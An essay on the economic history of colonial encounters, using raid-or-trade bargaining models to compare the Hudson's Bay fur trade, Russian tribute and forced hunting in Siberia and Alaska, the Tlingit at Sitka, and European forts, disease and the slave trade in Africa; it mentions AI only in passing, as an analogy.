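# When Technologically Superior Societies Traded with Weaker Ones and When They Took What They Had

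## The choice between trading and taking

Between about 1500 and 1900, Europeans and their settler descendants reached most of the inhabited world with ocean-going ships and firearms, backed by states or companies that could supply both at a distance. Many of the societies they met could not match them in a long war. The outcomes varied widely. The English Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, bought furs from Cree and other Indigenous hunters for about two centuries. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. The profit motive alone doesn't explain the difference, because both companies sought to profit from a product that local people already supplied. Nor does nationality, since Dutch merchants were also buying furs on the Hudson River in the 1620s.

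Economists and political scientists have tried to explain such contrasts by asking what the stronger side stood to gain or lose by taking. Some writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same question about people and future AI systems that are stronger than them.

### Trade, expropriation and dispossession

Here, the "stronger party" is the society better able to use force in a given encounter, and the "weaker party" is the other one. Neither term implies anything about worth. Trade is an exchange that each side could refuse and then carry on as before. Expropriation means taking land, goods or labour without the holder's free agreement, whether by force or by law. Dispossession means the loss of a people's land by any route, including purchases, debts and court rulings as well as war.

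A purchase made under threat looks like trade, with a price, a document and usually a signature, but a seller who refuses faces war or a slow loss of the means to live. For this reason, Eric Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a "false dichotomy" in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), a study of how the United States acquired Indian land. He describes American purchases as mixing real payment with bluff, fraud, displays of power and threats.

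Lawyers have disagreed sharply about whether Native American land cessions were sales or conquests. Felix Cohen, who founded American Indian law as a field of study, thought the price had satisfied the sellers except in a few cases of military duress. The Supreme Court wrote in 1955 that a treaty cession "was not a sale but the conquerors' will". Kades thinks most, but not all, of the evidence is against Cohen. A workable test for any particular cession is what would have happened if the sellers had refused.

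### Comparative advantage and its limits

The usual reason for expecting a strong society to trade with a weak one is comparative advantage, the result that two parties can both gain by specialising and exchanging even if one is better at producing everything. David Ricardo gave the standard illustration in 1817, in a chapter available as Econlib's *On Foreign Trade*. In his example, Portugal needs less labour than England to make both cloth and wine. A certain quantity of cloth takes 90 men a year to make in Portugal and 100 in England, while a certain quantity of wine takes 80 men in Portugal and 120 in England.

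If each country makes one lot of cloth and one of wine, the four lots take 390 man-years. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they take 360. When the two then swap one lot for one lot, England gets its wine for 100 man-years of cloth-making instead of 120 of wine-making, and Portugal gets its cloth for 80 man-years of wine-making instead of 90 of cloth-making. Both gain because the labour needed for wine, relative to cloth, differs between the countries. A lot of wine takes as much labour as 0.89 lots of cloth in Portugal and 1.2 lots in England. Both countries gain if a lot of wine trades for any amount of cloth between those two figures, but the labour requirements alone do not determine the price within that range.

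Ricardo showed that Portugal does better under "perfectly free commerce" than with no commercial connection to other countries, but he did not compare trade with seizure. In his example, Portugal needs 90 man-years of labor to make a quantity of cloth and 80 to get it by trade. Suppose it could instead land soldiers in England and seize the same cloth using 50. Portugal would then do best by raiding, even though neither country's comparative advantage had changed.

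Ricardo also assumed that people and capital would stay where they were. He accepted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better if the labour and capital used to make English cloth moved to Portugal. He thought this did not happen because owners fear for capital they cannot watch and most people dislike leaving the country of their birth. In settler colonies, people did leave, and they often wanted the inhabitants' land rather than anything the inhabitants made on it.

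In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso (2020) conclude that comparative advantage was not enough to keep the peace in North America. They point out that Quebec, New England and New York had a much larger fur trade than Acadia, the French settlement on the Bay of Fundy, yet had conflicts with Native peoples that Acadia avoided.

### The raid-or-trade model

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, treat seizure as an alternative to trade. They ask why Indians and whites resorted increasingly to warfare "if both sides prefer settlements to violence" (quoted in International Center for Law & Economics, *Raid or Trade?*). They answer that each side compares the cost of fighting for a resource with the cost of bargaining for it, and that those costs changed.

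Suppose settlers want land worth V to them, their chance of winning a war for it is p, and the war would cost them c. Fighting is then worth pV − c to them on average. Buying the land is worth V − m − t, where m is the price and t is the cost of bargaining, which includes finding out who has the right to sell, agreeing on a boundary and making the agreement stick. The settlers prefer to buy only while m is below (1 − p)V + c − t. The holders of the land make the same kind of comparison, and neither party accepts less from a bargain than it expects from a war.

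In an invented example, land is worth 100 to the settlers and 40 to its holders. The settlers would win a war with probability 0.9, war would cost each side 30, and bargaining is free. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 to the settlers, so they will pay at most 40 for the land. Fighting is worth 0.1 × 40 − 30 = −26 to the holders, which is worse than giving up the land for nothing, so they may accept almost any payment to avoid war.

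If the settlers could not make threats, the holders would refuse any offer below 40, and the price would be between 40 and 100. With the threat, the price is between 0 and 40. The holders are therefore no better off than if the settlers had never arrived, even though both sides do at least as well as they would by fighting.

Who pays for the army matters as much as how strong it is. If taxpayers elsewhere cover 25 of the settlers' 30 in war costs, fighting is worth 85 to the settlers and the most they will pay for the land drops to 15, even though the war destroys as much as before.

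| Situation | What fighting is worth to the settlers | The most they will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 60 | 40 |
| Taxpayers cover 25 of the war's cost | 85 | 15 |
| The two sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) | 20 | 80 |
| The land is worth only 30 to the settlers | −3 | 30, which the holders refuse |

When the sides are evenly matched, the settlers would pay up to 80 for the land, so the price can exceed 40 and the holders can gain from a sale. The 80 consists of 50 for the settlers' even chance of losing the war and getting no land, and 30 for the cost of the war they avoid. Where the newcomers have little use for the land, war is not worth its cost, so the threat of it is not credible and the holders stay where they are. Any trade between the two sides then has to be in goods.

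Bargaining costs can make war more attractive than trade. Suppose that taxpayers cover 25 and that negotiating costs the settlers 20. The settlers would then gain 80 from getting the land for free and 85 from fighting for it, so the holders would have to give up the land and pay 5 more to keep the peace. Shawn Regan's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, uses the costs of bargaining and fighting to explain the growth of warfare on the American frontier. Eastern tribes farmed land with recognised boundaries, which kept bargaining costs low. The Plains peoples followed the bison and had claims that were harder to define or enforce, and after the Civil War a standing army made fighting cheap for the settlers. The timing roughly fits this explanation, since Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790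 to 1840.

### Cheap land without a war

A purchase can therefore be peaceful and the price still very low. Even where there were many treaties and payments and few battles, the sellers may not have been free to refuse, and force may still have mattered. Kades argues that the expected result of a war limited what the United States had to pay, which is why it seldom needed to fight. American leaders made this calculation openly. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win nothing but the soil, and that buying the soil would cost less.

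Plymouth Colony lost one in twelve of its adult men in King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, and more than half its towns were damaged or destroyed. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on the terms of American Indian treaties, concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

The gains from freely trading land may have been very large. Kades repeats an estimate that a European immigrant needed about two acres to live on, while Indians needed up to a thousand times more. The higher figure can only describe people who lived by hunting, and it fits poorly with Regan's description of the eastern tribes as mainly farmers. Where it does apply, one would expect free sellers to trade small parts of their territory for large amounts of tools, cloth and guns. Kades argues that the United States instead got nearly all the land and nearly all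 of the gain.

The worked example fixes the odds and the costs before bargaining begins, but in practice the stronger party can change them first. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this as a sequence in which the settlers choose a level of violence, the Indigenous people choose how much to resist, and the settlers then make an offer for the land. A refusal leads to all-out war. Violence here includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game or spreads disease. In their solution, the settlers use violence before the offer because it lets them pay less for the land.

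The same thing happens in the invented example. If an earlier campaign raises the settlers' chance of winning to 0.95 and cuts their cost of war to 15, the most they will pay falls from 40 to 20. A campaign costing 10 would pay for itself if the holders could otherwise have held out for the full 40. This result comes from a model and doesn't measure any actual treaty, but it makes it difficult to count a signed sale as consent. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo doubt that consent was possible in many of these exchanges.

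The western wars may have had a cause other than unclear property rights. A people more attached to its land, or less in need of settler goods, would be harder to buy out, and that alone could lead to more fighting. The two explanations are hard to separate because the peoples of the Plains may have differed from those of the East in all these ways.

### Why wars happen anyway

If both sides lose something by fighting, there should nearly always be a bargain that both prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows this with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. This range exists because of the costs of fighting. If one side is stronger, the range shifts in its favor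 but does not disappear. The winner's expectation of profit therefore cannot explain a war by itself, because the winner could have taken most of that profit without fighting.

Bargaining can fail when the parties misjudge their relative strength. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because neither can take the other's word when a weak side gains by looking strong and a strong side may gain by concealing a tactic or an ally. Kades thinks this over-optimism was common in early North America, where weapons were changing and each side knew little about the other, but that one or two defeats usually ended it in a given region.

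Promises that cannot bind are a harder problem, because better information does not make them binding. Suppose a growing settler colony offers its neighbours a permanent boundary. In twenty years the colony will be able to break the agreement without much harm to itself, and no court can enforce it. The neighbours may prefer to fight now, while their chances are better, even though both sides would gain from a truly permanent boundary. Fearon attributes preventive war to this inability to commit, not to the shift in power by itself. On a frontier, both sides could have this difficulty. Some Indigenous leaders could not hold their warriors to an agreement, and the American government had limited success in restraining settlers who provoked hostilities.

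Wars also happen because the leaders who order them do not bear the costs. Fearon sets this explanation aside because he is asking why states acting as single rational units would fight, but he calls it "very important empirically". It is probably the most important explanation for colonial history. The settlers with the taxpayer-funded army are an example. Candela and Geloso base their account of Acadia on the absence of this problem, arguing that because decisions needed wide consent, a small group found it difficult to keep the gains from fighting and pass the costs to everyone else.

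Fearon gives less weight to disputes over things that cannot be divided, since a payment of money or goods can usually compensate the side that goes without. That depends on the weaker party wanting what the stronger one offers. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, settlers cannot buy out a people that places no value on their compensation.

### What to look for in the cases

The choice should depend a good deal on whether the newcomers wanted the land itself or something its holders produced on it. Kades suggests that French fur traders had more peaceful relations with Indians than British farmers did because the French needed skilled trappers, while farms destroyed the forests that hunters depended on. A need for labour favours trade less clearly than a need for skill does, because a conqueror can force people to dig or carry. Disease could reduce a people's numbers and power to resist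 within a few years, or it could keep the Europeans out.

How hard it was to overcome resistance depended on weapons, numbers and terrain, and on whether a rival power would sell guns to the weaker party or bid against the stronger one for the weaker party's land. A government that made itself the only lawful buyer removed the competing bids. In each case, the people who paid for the soldiers may or may not have been the people who got the land.

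Kades assumes that self-interest is enough to explain the pattern, and that Europeans would have been more brutal, or more humane, if either had cost them less. This is a strong claim, and the cases could count against it. If a government knowingly paid more than it had to, that would be evidence that something other than self-interest restrained it. There would be evidence for motives that none of these models includes if a government fought at its own expense when it knew that buying was cheaper.

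## Furs by trade on Hudson Bay and by tribute in Siberia and Alaska

The Hudson's Bay Company and the Russian Empire both grew rich on furs that other people caught. English and French hatters wanted beaver wool for felt. Russia had no gold or silver mines in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so it relied on Siberian furs for hard currency, according to Bychkov (1993). Hunters in northern Canada exchanged their pelts for goods they had chosen, while Russians in Siberia and the Aleutian Islands demanded pelts as tribute and often held members of the hunters' families until they got them.

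### Prices at York Factory

York Factory, at the mouth of the Nelson River on Hudson Bay, was the company's largest post. In the early eighteenth century its staff stayed on the coast and waited for Cree and Assiniboine traders to bring furs down the rivers. Many of these traders were middlemen who had bought the furs from hunters further away.

The trade used no money, and the company kept its accounts in "made beaver", a unit equal to the price of one prime beaver skin. On its official price list, a gallon of brandy cost 4 made beaver and a blanket cost 7. A marten skin counted for a third of a made beaver, so a blanket cost 21 marten skins. The company encouraged its post managers to charge more than the list price, and they had to account to London for the difference.

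The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis (2001), in *Agents of their Own Desires*, used these accounts to work out what the traders received. In 1730 the traders brought in furs worth 47,656 made beaver at list prices and bought goods with a list value of 31,834. The managers also gave them presents worth 1,900 in ceremonies before trading. In all, they received goods worth 33,734 made beaver, or 70.8 per cent of the list value of their furs. Carlos and Lewis use this percentage as a price index. They warn that a figure below 100 does not mean the company was cheating, since the list was mainly an accounting device.

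The index stayed near 70 until the 1730s, when French traders moved inland and began to meet the canoes heading for the bay. By the early 1750s it had reached 115. Carlos and Lewis attribute the increase both to French competition and to rising fur prices in Europe. The timing suggests that the company passed on little of the European rise until it had a rival. A beaver pelt sold in London for about 5 shillings between 1713 and 1722, and for 7 to 9 shillings in most years from 1723 to 1745. But the price at York Factory did not jump until 1738, the year the French trader La Vérendrye set up a post in its hinterland.

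The index leaves out the quality of goods, which mattered a good deal. Native traders turned down goods they thought poor, and before the French arrived the company tried to attract them with better goods rather than higher prices. In 1714 the London office told York Factory's governor not to sell Brazilian tobacco to his own employees unless it was too damaged for the Indians to buy.

### What the hunters gained, and what happened to the beaver

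Before 1720, more than 60 per cent of Native traders' spending at York Factory went on what Carlos and Lewis call producer goods, mostly guns, powder and shot. By the 1740s that share was falling to about 30 per cent, and traders were spending a larger share on cloth, tobacco and alcohol. Alcohol was a smaller part of the trade than people often assume. The post supplied less than 500 gallons in 1740, which Carlos and Lewis put at no more than ten two-ounce drinks a year for each adult in the region. A few people may have drunk more than that average. If the 5 per cent of people who took part in the trade drank it all, they would have had about 100 drinks each.

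In *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy* (2001), Carlos and Lewis found that Native hunters put more effort into the fur trade as fur prices rose, and spent more of their income on luxuries. They fitted a model of consumer behaviour to the company's accounts to test an older view that hunters wanted a fixed quantity of European goods, and so worked less when prices rose.

In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Carlos and Lewis go further and argue that these hunters lived better than most workers in Europe. They judge that the hunters ate far better than English workers but had worse housing, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. It is also unclear how much of this standard of living came from the company, since they estimate that at least 75 to 80 per cent of Native labour still went into hunting, gathering and other work outside the fur trade.

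The higher prices also encouraged hunters to kill too many beaver. Nobody counted the animals, so Carlos and Lewis estimated their numbers with a standard model of population growth. In the model, a population of X beaver grows by aX − bX² in a year, where a is the fastest possible rate of growth and b reflects the limits of food and space. They then subtracted the harvest. Growth is greatest when the population is at half its natural maximum, so that is when hunters can take the largest catch that the stock can replace every year.

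Carlos and Lewis combined the company's harvest figures with modern estimates of beaver density and found that stocks stayed near this level until the 1730s, then fell to about half of it. The same formula implies that a stock that low can replace only three-quarters of the largest sustainable catch. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver a year in 1740–43 and 15,500 in the 1760s. Some of that fall was probably because pelts went to the French instead. But the fall was steeper at Fort Albany, another post on the bay, from nearly 23,000 a year in 1748–49 to 3,600 in 1770.

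The hunters traded freely, but they depleted the beaver that their trade depended on. They could have killed fewer, but Carlos and Lewis think custom gave them too little reason to. Outsiders could not take furs for trade on another group's territory, but they could kill beaver there for food. This rule protected people from starvation, but it also meant that a hunter who spared a beaver could not count on finding it the next year.

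### Why the company did not seize furs

Carlos and Lewis describe the bay as a place where "neither side was in a position to coerce the other". York Factory drew its furs from nearly a million square kilometres. Estimates for the three main peoples living there total about 8,600, which is probably too low but gives more than 100 square kilometres per person. With its small staff on the coast, the company could not have found most of these hunters in a subarctic winter, let alone made them trap, and it relied on local people for some of its food.

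The post's staff could have robbed visiting traders, but would have gained only one summer's furs. Each household or community decided for itself whether to make the journey, and after a robbery it could have stayed at home or gone to the French. Kettles, blankets and guns had probably become necessities for many families, so they would have found it hard to give up European goods altogether, but much easier to change suppliers once there was a second one.

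The company also had no use for the land beyond its posts. War among its suppliers reduced its supply of furs, so it tried to keep the peace and even set up separate posts for peoples who were old enemies. The Europeans were willing to use force against each other, since they could capture a fort and everything in it but not the skill of several thousand scattered hunters. French forces captured Fort Albany and another English post in 1686 and held them until 1693.

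### Tribute and hostages in Siberia

Russia's fur tribute was called yasak. Sergei Bakhrushin's *Yasak (Fur Tribute) in Siberia in the Seventeenth Century*, a 1927 study translated in 2016, shows that the tsars often took over the tribute from Tatar and Mongol rulers. The tsars kept many of the same districts and the same local chiefs as collectors, and they built forts with garrisons to support the chiefs.

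Paying yasak was a sign of submission, and people cared about this as well as about the furs. Even where the number of pelts was much the same, it mattered to those who paid whether they gave them as yasak or as an offering. In 1645 an envoy of a Kalmyk group told the Russians that his people would not pay yasak but would give one fox or marten for each warrior as an offering.

Siberian peoples, like the Cree, often dealt with more than one power, but it helped them less. French and English traders on Hudson Bay had to offer more goods to attract the same hunters, while rival tribute collectors in Siberia offered nothing, and at worst the hunters paid twice. Bakhrushin found that Russians and Mongols sometimes divided the tribute-payers and more often agreed to take turns collecting. In 1608 the Mat people gave the Russians only 60 sables and said they had nothing more to pay with, because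 they had been fighting the Mongol ruler who used to take their tribute.

To ensure payment, Russian officials took hostages, called *amanats*, preferably the heads of families and clans or their close relatives. *The Amanats Give Sin According to Their Faith* concludes that this worked in most of Siberia but failed among the Chukchi of the far north-east. Russians also did some of the trapping themselves, so they depended less on local hunters than the Hudson's Bay Company did. Bychkov reports that they had depleted the furs of western Siberia by the end of the sixteenth century. Etkind, in *Barrels of fur* (2011), argues that the fur trade brought many northern peoples to the edge of extermination.

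### Forced hunting in the Aleutian Islands

The Russians needed local skill much more in Alaska. After Vitus Bering's expedition of 1741 returned with sea otter pelts, private fur hunters sailed for the Aleutian Islands. The islanders, who call themselves Unangan and whom the Russians called Aleuts, hunted sea otters from kayaks with harpoons, which few Russians could do. If a need for skilled labour protects the people who have the skill, the Aleuts should have been fairly safe.

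Lepola's *The Aleuts and the Pacific Eskimo in the colonial economy* describes how Russian foremen in Alaska forced half the Native men between 18 and 50 to hunt while holding their relatives hostage. The National Library of Medicine's *1745* records that Russians on the island of Attu killed 15 women and children that year as an example to others. The Aleuts and their neighbours to the east revolted in 1761 and held out until 1766, when the merchant Ivan Solov'ev attacked the islands with a large armed force.

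The National Park Service's *Three Villages Under the Russian-American Company* gives an estimate of 7,500 to 9,500 Aleuts when the Russians arrived. About 3,000 were left in 1792 and 2,300 around 1830, a loss of 69 to 76 per cent. Recent archaeology suggests the starting figure is too low. Coppock (1970), in *Interactions Between Russians and Native Americans in Alaska, 1741-1840*, used an older estimate of 16,000, which makes the loss about nine-tenths. He attributes it to violence, disease and starvation, but nobody can say with confidence how many died of each. Forced hunting contributed to both deaths at sea and hunger, since men away hunting sea otters could not catch food for their villages.

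In 1799 the tsar gave the Russian-American Company a monopoly of the trade. Its charter of 1821 still allowed it to draft half the island men aged 18 to 50. The chiefs chose the men and were to leave enough in each family to feed the village, and the company had to release those who wished to go after three years. Islanders who hunted on their own could sell furs only to the company. According to Lepola, the hunters were paid at least a fifth of what Russian hunters got for the same furs.

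The Aleut population fell by 60 to 68 per cent in the half-century before 1792 and by 23 per cent in the four decades after. The decline may have slowed because a permanent monopoly had more to lose from the death of its hunters than a crew that planned to fill one ship and go home. The company did sometimes hand out its own supplies to prevent starvation. But the worst violence had ended before the monopoly began, and the most vulnerable people may already have died, so the slower decline is weak evidence that the company's interest in keeping its hunters alive protected anyone. The Aleuts were still forced labourers under the new charter, and seven people starved to death in the village of Kashega in 1822.

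### The Tlingit at Sitka

The same Russians had a different experience with the Tlingit, about 10,000 people along the coast of southeast Alaska. In 1799 Alexander Baranov, the company's chief manager in Alaska, negotiated with a local chief for land near Sitka and built a post there. According to the National Park Service's *The Tlingit*, the two sides could have been convenient trading partners, because the Russians wanted furs and the Tlingit wanted tobacco, sugar and firearms. But the local clan came to believe that submission would mean unpaid work for the company and allegiance to the tsar.

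The Tlingit could also sell furs to the British and American ships already trading along the coast. The Russians had asked foreign traders not to pay for furs with guns and ammunition, but few complied. In June 1802 Tlingit warriors destroyed the Russian post. The National Park Service's *Sitka Administrative History* reports that 20 Russians and up to 130 Aleuts, a people the Russians had conquered, were killed, and that the attackers took more than 4,000 sea otter pelts.

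Baranov came back in 1804 with 1,150 men and four ships carrying cannon. About 750 Tlingit had built a fort behind shallow tidal flats to keep the ships at a distance. They beat back the first assault, and only cannon fire from one of the ships saved the landing party, according to the National Park Service's *Battle of 1804*. But the Tlingit's reserve of gunpowder had blown up in a canoe shortly before the battle. They withdrew across the mountains a few days after the assault, and the Russians fortified the site of their old village.

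Russia held Sitka until it sold its claim to Alaska in 1867, but it controlled little beyond the stockade. The Tlingit blockaded Sitka Sound from a fort on a neighbouring island, and American traders set up a station nearby to buy from the Tlingit, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Archaeologists Identify Famed Fort Where Indigenous Tlingits Fought Russian Forces*. The Tlingit also sold the Russians furs, fish and game at a guarded market by the stockade, and the Russians, who were short of food, needed them to come. This trade took place almost entirely at Sitka because Russian traders thought it too dangerous to go anywhere else, according to an account cited by Coppock.

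Guns were only part of the difference. Coppock argues that the Tlingit's earlier contact with other traders cannot explain their survival by itself, and he gives more weight to how the Aleut and Tlingit organized their villages. An Aleut village was small and had a single chief, so the Russians could control it by killing or kidnapping one man, then move on to the next island. A Tlingit village was larger and contained several clans, each with ties to other villages, so attacking one leader made enemies in many places without giving the Russians control of any of them.

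### Being needed and being able to refuse

The Aleuts' experience is strong evidence that people are not safe just because someone needs their labour. The Russians forced Aleut men to do skilled work, hunting at sea, by holding their families hostage. An overseer could not easily tell whether a hunter out alone was doing his best, but the Russians did not have to watch him. He had to return for his family, and they could count his pelts when he did.

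This worked because Aleut families lived in small coastal villages that armed men could reach by ship, whereas the families of Cree hunters were scattered across the forests far from York Factory. The Tlingit could destroy a Russian post, and after 1804 they could still close the waters around Sitka. The Russians depended on local hunters in both the Aleut and Tlingit parts of Alaska, and they traded where they had failed to take control.

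If the stronger party needs labour, it has a reason to keep some workers alive. The rules of 1821 that left men in the villages to catch food are probably an example. But the stronger party may still force people to work, and they may die at a very high rate, especially if it expects to leave soon or can find more workers on another island. To get a good price, the weaker party must also be able to withhold its labour or sell it to someone else. The price index at York Factory rose from 70 to 115 after the French arrived, although the company had needed the hunters just as much before.

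### How the Canadian trade ended

Smallpox spread through the Hudson's Bay Company's hinterland in 1781–82 and killed a large part of the Cree, Assiniboine and other peoples who supplied it. The company had fewer hunters to buy from but still no use for their land, so it went on trading. The survivors could still choose between buyers. After Britain conquered New France in 1763, merchants in Montreal took over the French trade, and their North West Company competed with the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821.

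According to Carlos and Lewis, the merged company was the only buyer until the late 1840s, when it began to face serious competition from the south. The merger weakened the hunters' bargaining power but did not take their land. The company paid in credit rather than cash, so hunters had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs. *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* reports that the company began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when railways were bringing rival traders closer.

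That changed when Canada wanted the prairies for farming. Under English law, the charter of 1670 had made the company the owner of all the land that drained into Hudson Bay, known as Rupert's Land. For two centuries this claim had little effect on the people who lived there. In 1869 the company agreed to give up its claim for £300,000, and Canada took possession of the land in 1870. Neither the company nor Canada asked for the inhabitants' consent. The Métis of the Red River settlement, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, set up their own government and forced Canada to negotiate before Manitoba joined as a new province.

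Between 1871 and 1877 Canada signed seven numbered treaties that covered most of the prairies. In the government's version, the First Nations ceded their land in return for reserves, small annual payments and help with farming. Many of their leaders had reason to want an agreement because settlers were coming and the bison, which fed the peoples of the plains, were disappearing. By about 1880 commercial hunting had nearly wiped out the herds in Canada.

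Those who refused to sign had little choice in the end. Big Bear, a Plains Cree leader, held out for better terms and signed only in 1882, when his followers were starving and the government was withholding food from those outside the treaty. Canada was in much less of a hurry far to the north, where the soil was of no use to farmers, and did not bring the Cree at York Factory into a treaty until 1910.

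## Disease, coastal forts and credit in West and west-central Africa

The Portuguese built a castle at Elmina, in what is now Ghana, in 1482. Four centuries later, Europeans still governed little of tropical Africa beyond a string of ports and forts, although they had ships and cannon that nobody on the coast could match. The main exception was Angola, where the Portuguese fought their way inland from Luanda after 1575 with largely African armies. Elsewhere, Europeans died in great numbers, and they mostly paid rent and bought what African merchants brought to the shore.

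### Death rates on the coast

According to Philip Curtin's *The White Man's Grave* (1961), 300 to 700 of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived in the late eighteenth century died within a year. Among those who survived, 80 to 120 per 1,000 died each year after that.

Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths among Europeans. Local people caught malaria in infancy. Many died, but the survivors stayed resistant as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them. Yellow fever is milder in children and leaves survivors immune for life. Europeans caught both diseases as adults, and their doctors made things worse by bleeding them. In the early nineteenth century, a doctor treating a fever might take more than 100 ounces of blood from a patient who had about 180.

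Curtin's best-known figure is that 483 of every 1,000 enlisted men among British troops died each year between 1819 and 1836, against 209 of every 1,000 officers. It comes from an army report by Major Tulloch, but *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops*, an 1841 review of his work, explains that the total for Sierra Leone included many men who had died in the Gambia, and that without them the rate was about 350 per 1,000. In the Gambia itself, 279 men died in nineteen months from a force that seldom had more than 120 on shore at once. Over the same months, a detachment of 40 to 50 black soldiers from a West India regiment lost one man.

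Many of the white soldiers were convicts who had enlisted to reduce their punishment, and heavy drinking may have killed some of them. But 54 of 89 missionaries who arrived between 1804 and 1825 also died there, according to an 1840 review of Tulloch's *Statistical Reports*.

The trading companies' pay records cover a longer period. *New data on European mortality in West Africa* (Feinberg 1974) uses those of the Dutch West India Company, and *Socioeconomic Differences in Mortality among European Settlers in Pre-Colonial Western Africa* (Öberg and Rönnbäck 2017) follows 3,764 employees of the English Royal African Company.

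| Group | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch company staff, Gold Coast, 1719–60 | just under 200 | Feinberg |
| English company staff, four parts of the coast, 1683–1766 | 277 | Calculated from Öberg and Rönnbäck |
| British enlisted men, 1819–36 | 483 | Curtin |
| British officials, Gold Coast, 1881–97 | 76 | Curtin |

Feinberg thinks the Dutch figure may be more typical than the higher ones, but it would still have been ruinous for an army. At the soldiers' rate, keeping 1,000 men in the field would have required 483 replacements a year, not counting losses in battle. In *Mortality among European settlers in pre-colonial West Africa*, Öberg and Rönnbäck (2016) found that the death rate rose with both the share of newcomers and the total number of Europeans present. An invasion would have increased both, so the real number of replacements would probably have been higher.

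### Rent for the forts

African armies were also hard to beat. In 1625 a large Dutch force failed to take Elmina from the Portuguese, largely because the town's African soldiers ambushed it, according to Digital Kormantin, a history project at the University of Rochester. In 1824 the army of Asante, an inland empire that dominated much of what is now Ghana, defeated a British force and killed the governor, Sir Charles MacCarthy.

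A fort's cannon could keep rival ships away, but its garrison depended on the neighbouring town for food, water and trade, which the Europeans had to pay for. In March and April 1751 the English company paid £24 in ground rent and water charges. It also paid Cudjoe, an official and interpreter at Cape Coast, £70 a year, and gave the town's elders a flask of rum every week.

The Dutch paid the king of Asante two ounces of gold a month. *The "Elmina Note"*, a study of this payment, found that in the late nineteenth century everyone agreed on the amount but not on what it meant. The Dutch called it a stipend, while the Asante king called it tribute and said it proved that Elmina was his. When the Dutch handed the town to Britain in 1872, this disagreement helped cause a war in which the British invaded Asante in 1874.

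By the early eighteenth century the Dutch, English and Danes all had forts on the Gold Coast, some within a few miles of each other. An African merchant who disliked one company's price could try another. The rulers could therefore choose among buyers and withhold what the Europeans wanted, the same two advantages that had protected the hunters who supplied York Factory.

### The people who paid for the trade

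Much of this trade was in captives. European ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa for sale in the Americas between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s. The captain and the African merchant could each refuse a bargain and expected to gain from it, but the captives they traded had no such choice and lost their freedom. Under a model based only on whether the two powerful parties chose exchange over war, this trade would count as a success.

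High European death rates may have encouraged the slave trade. They made it hard for Europeans to take African land and run plantations on it, but planters in the Caribbean and Brazil could still buy enslaved Africans.

Guns may have made the slave trade grow. A ruler who refused to sell captives would find it harder to buy muskets and gunpowder, and neighbours who had bought them could raid his people. In a 2018 article, the economist Warren Whatley tested this idea by comparing the gunpowder that British ships took to Africa each year in the eighteenth century with the number of captives they carried away. Unusually large deliveries of gunpowder led to more captives, and more captives then led to more gunpowder imports over the next two or three years. He ran the same test on 17 other imported goods and did not find the effect. His data cover only British trade and cannot show why any particular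 war began. The historian John Thornton argues that African rulers usually went to war for their own political reasons and then sold their prisoners.

Nathan Nunn, another economist, used shipping records and documents that gave captives' ethnic origins to estimate, in a 2008 article, how many people each modern African country had lost to slave traders between 1400 and 1900. The countries that had lost the most people for their size tended to be the poorest in 2000. One objection is that places that were already poor might have sold the most people. Nunn replied that the slave trades had drawn most heavily on densely populated areas, and he took dense population as a sign of early prosperity. He also found that countries closer to the overseas slave markets lost more people and became poorer.

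That second test works only if distance from the slave markets affected later income only through the slave trade, which is hard to show because distance could also have influenced other trade or later colonial policy. His sample is also about fifty countries with modern borders, many of them neighbours with much shared history, so they give less independent evidence than fifty unrelated countries would.

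### Paying in advance in Angola

In the later nineteenth century, merchants on the Angolan coast relied on caravans to fetch ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from the interior. Some caravan leaders were Portuguese or of mixed descent, and many were Ovimbundu, a people from the highlands of central Angola. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, including armed guards and often enslaved porters. The villages it visited, around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers, were mostly unfortified and could get guns only from the caravans.

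Cree hunters could punish a bad buyer by staying away from his post, but these villagers stayed where they were and the caravan came to them. It could rob a village, leave for the coast, and return to rob it again. In *Trading with Bandits*, Peter Leeson (2007) asks how trade was possible in such conditions. His evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders themselves.

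Leeson describes the problem as a game. The village first decides whether to produce a surplus or only enough to live on. The caravan then decides whether to stay at home, trade or rob. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying at home is worth 20 to the caravan. If the village has a surplus, trading for it is worth 60 and stealing it is worth 100, so the caravan steals it. If the village has only enough to live on, robbery is worth just 10 after the cost of the journey, so the caravan stays at home. The villagers foresee this and produce no surplus. This keeps them safe, but they get no cloth or tobacco, and the caravan gets no ivory.

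Credit gave villagers a way to trade with caravans that might otherwise rob them. The caravan handed over its goods first, and the villagers then went to find the ivory, wax or rubber to pay for them. The caravan could not steal what the villagers had not yet collected. It also could not easily take back its own goods, because the villagers preferred things they would soon use up, such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth.

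The caravan now has to wait for its 60, which is worth 60d today. Here d is the caravan's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient trader. The caravan prefers lending to staying at home if d is more than one-third. Less patient caravans stay at home, because robbery is still worth only 10. If the caravan lends, the village can trade without keeping anything worth stealing.

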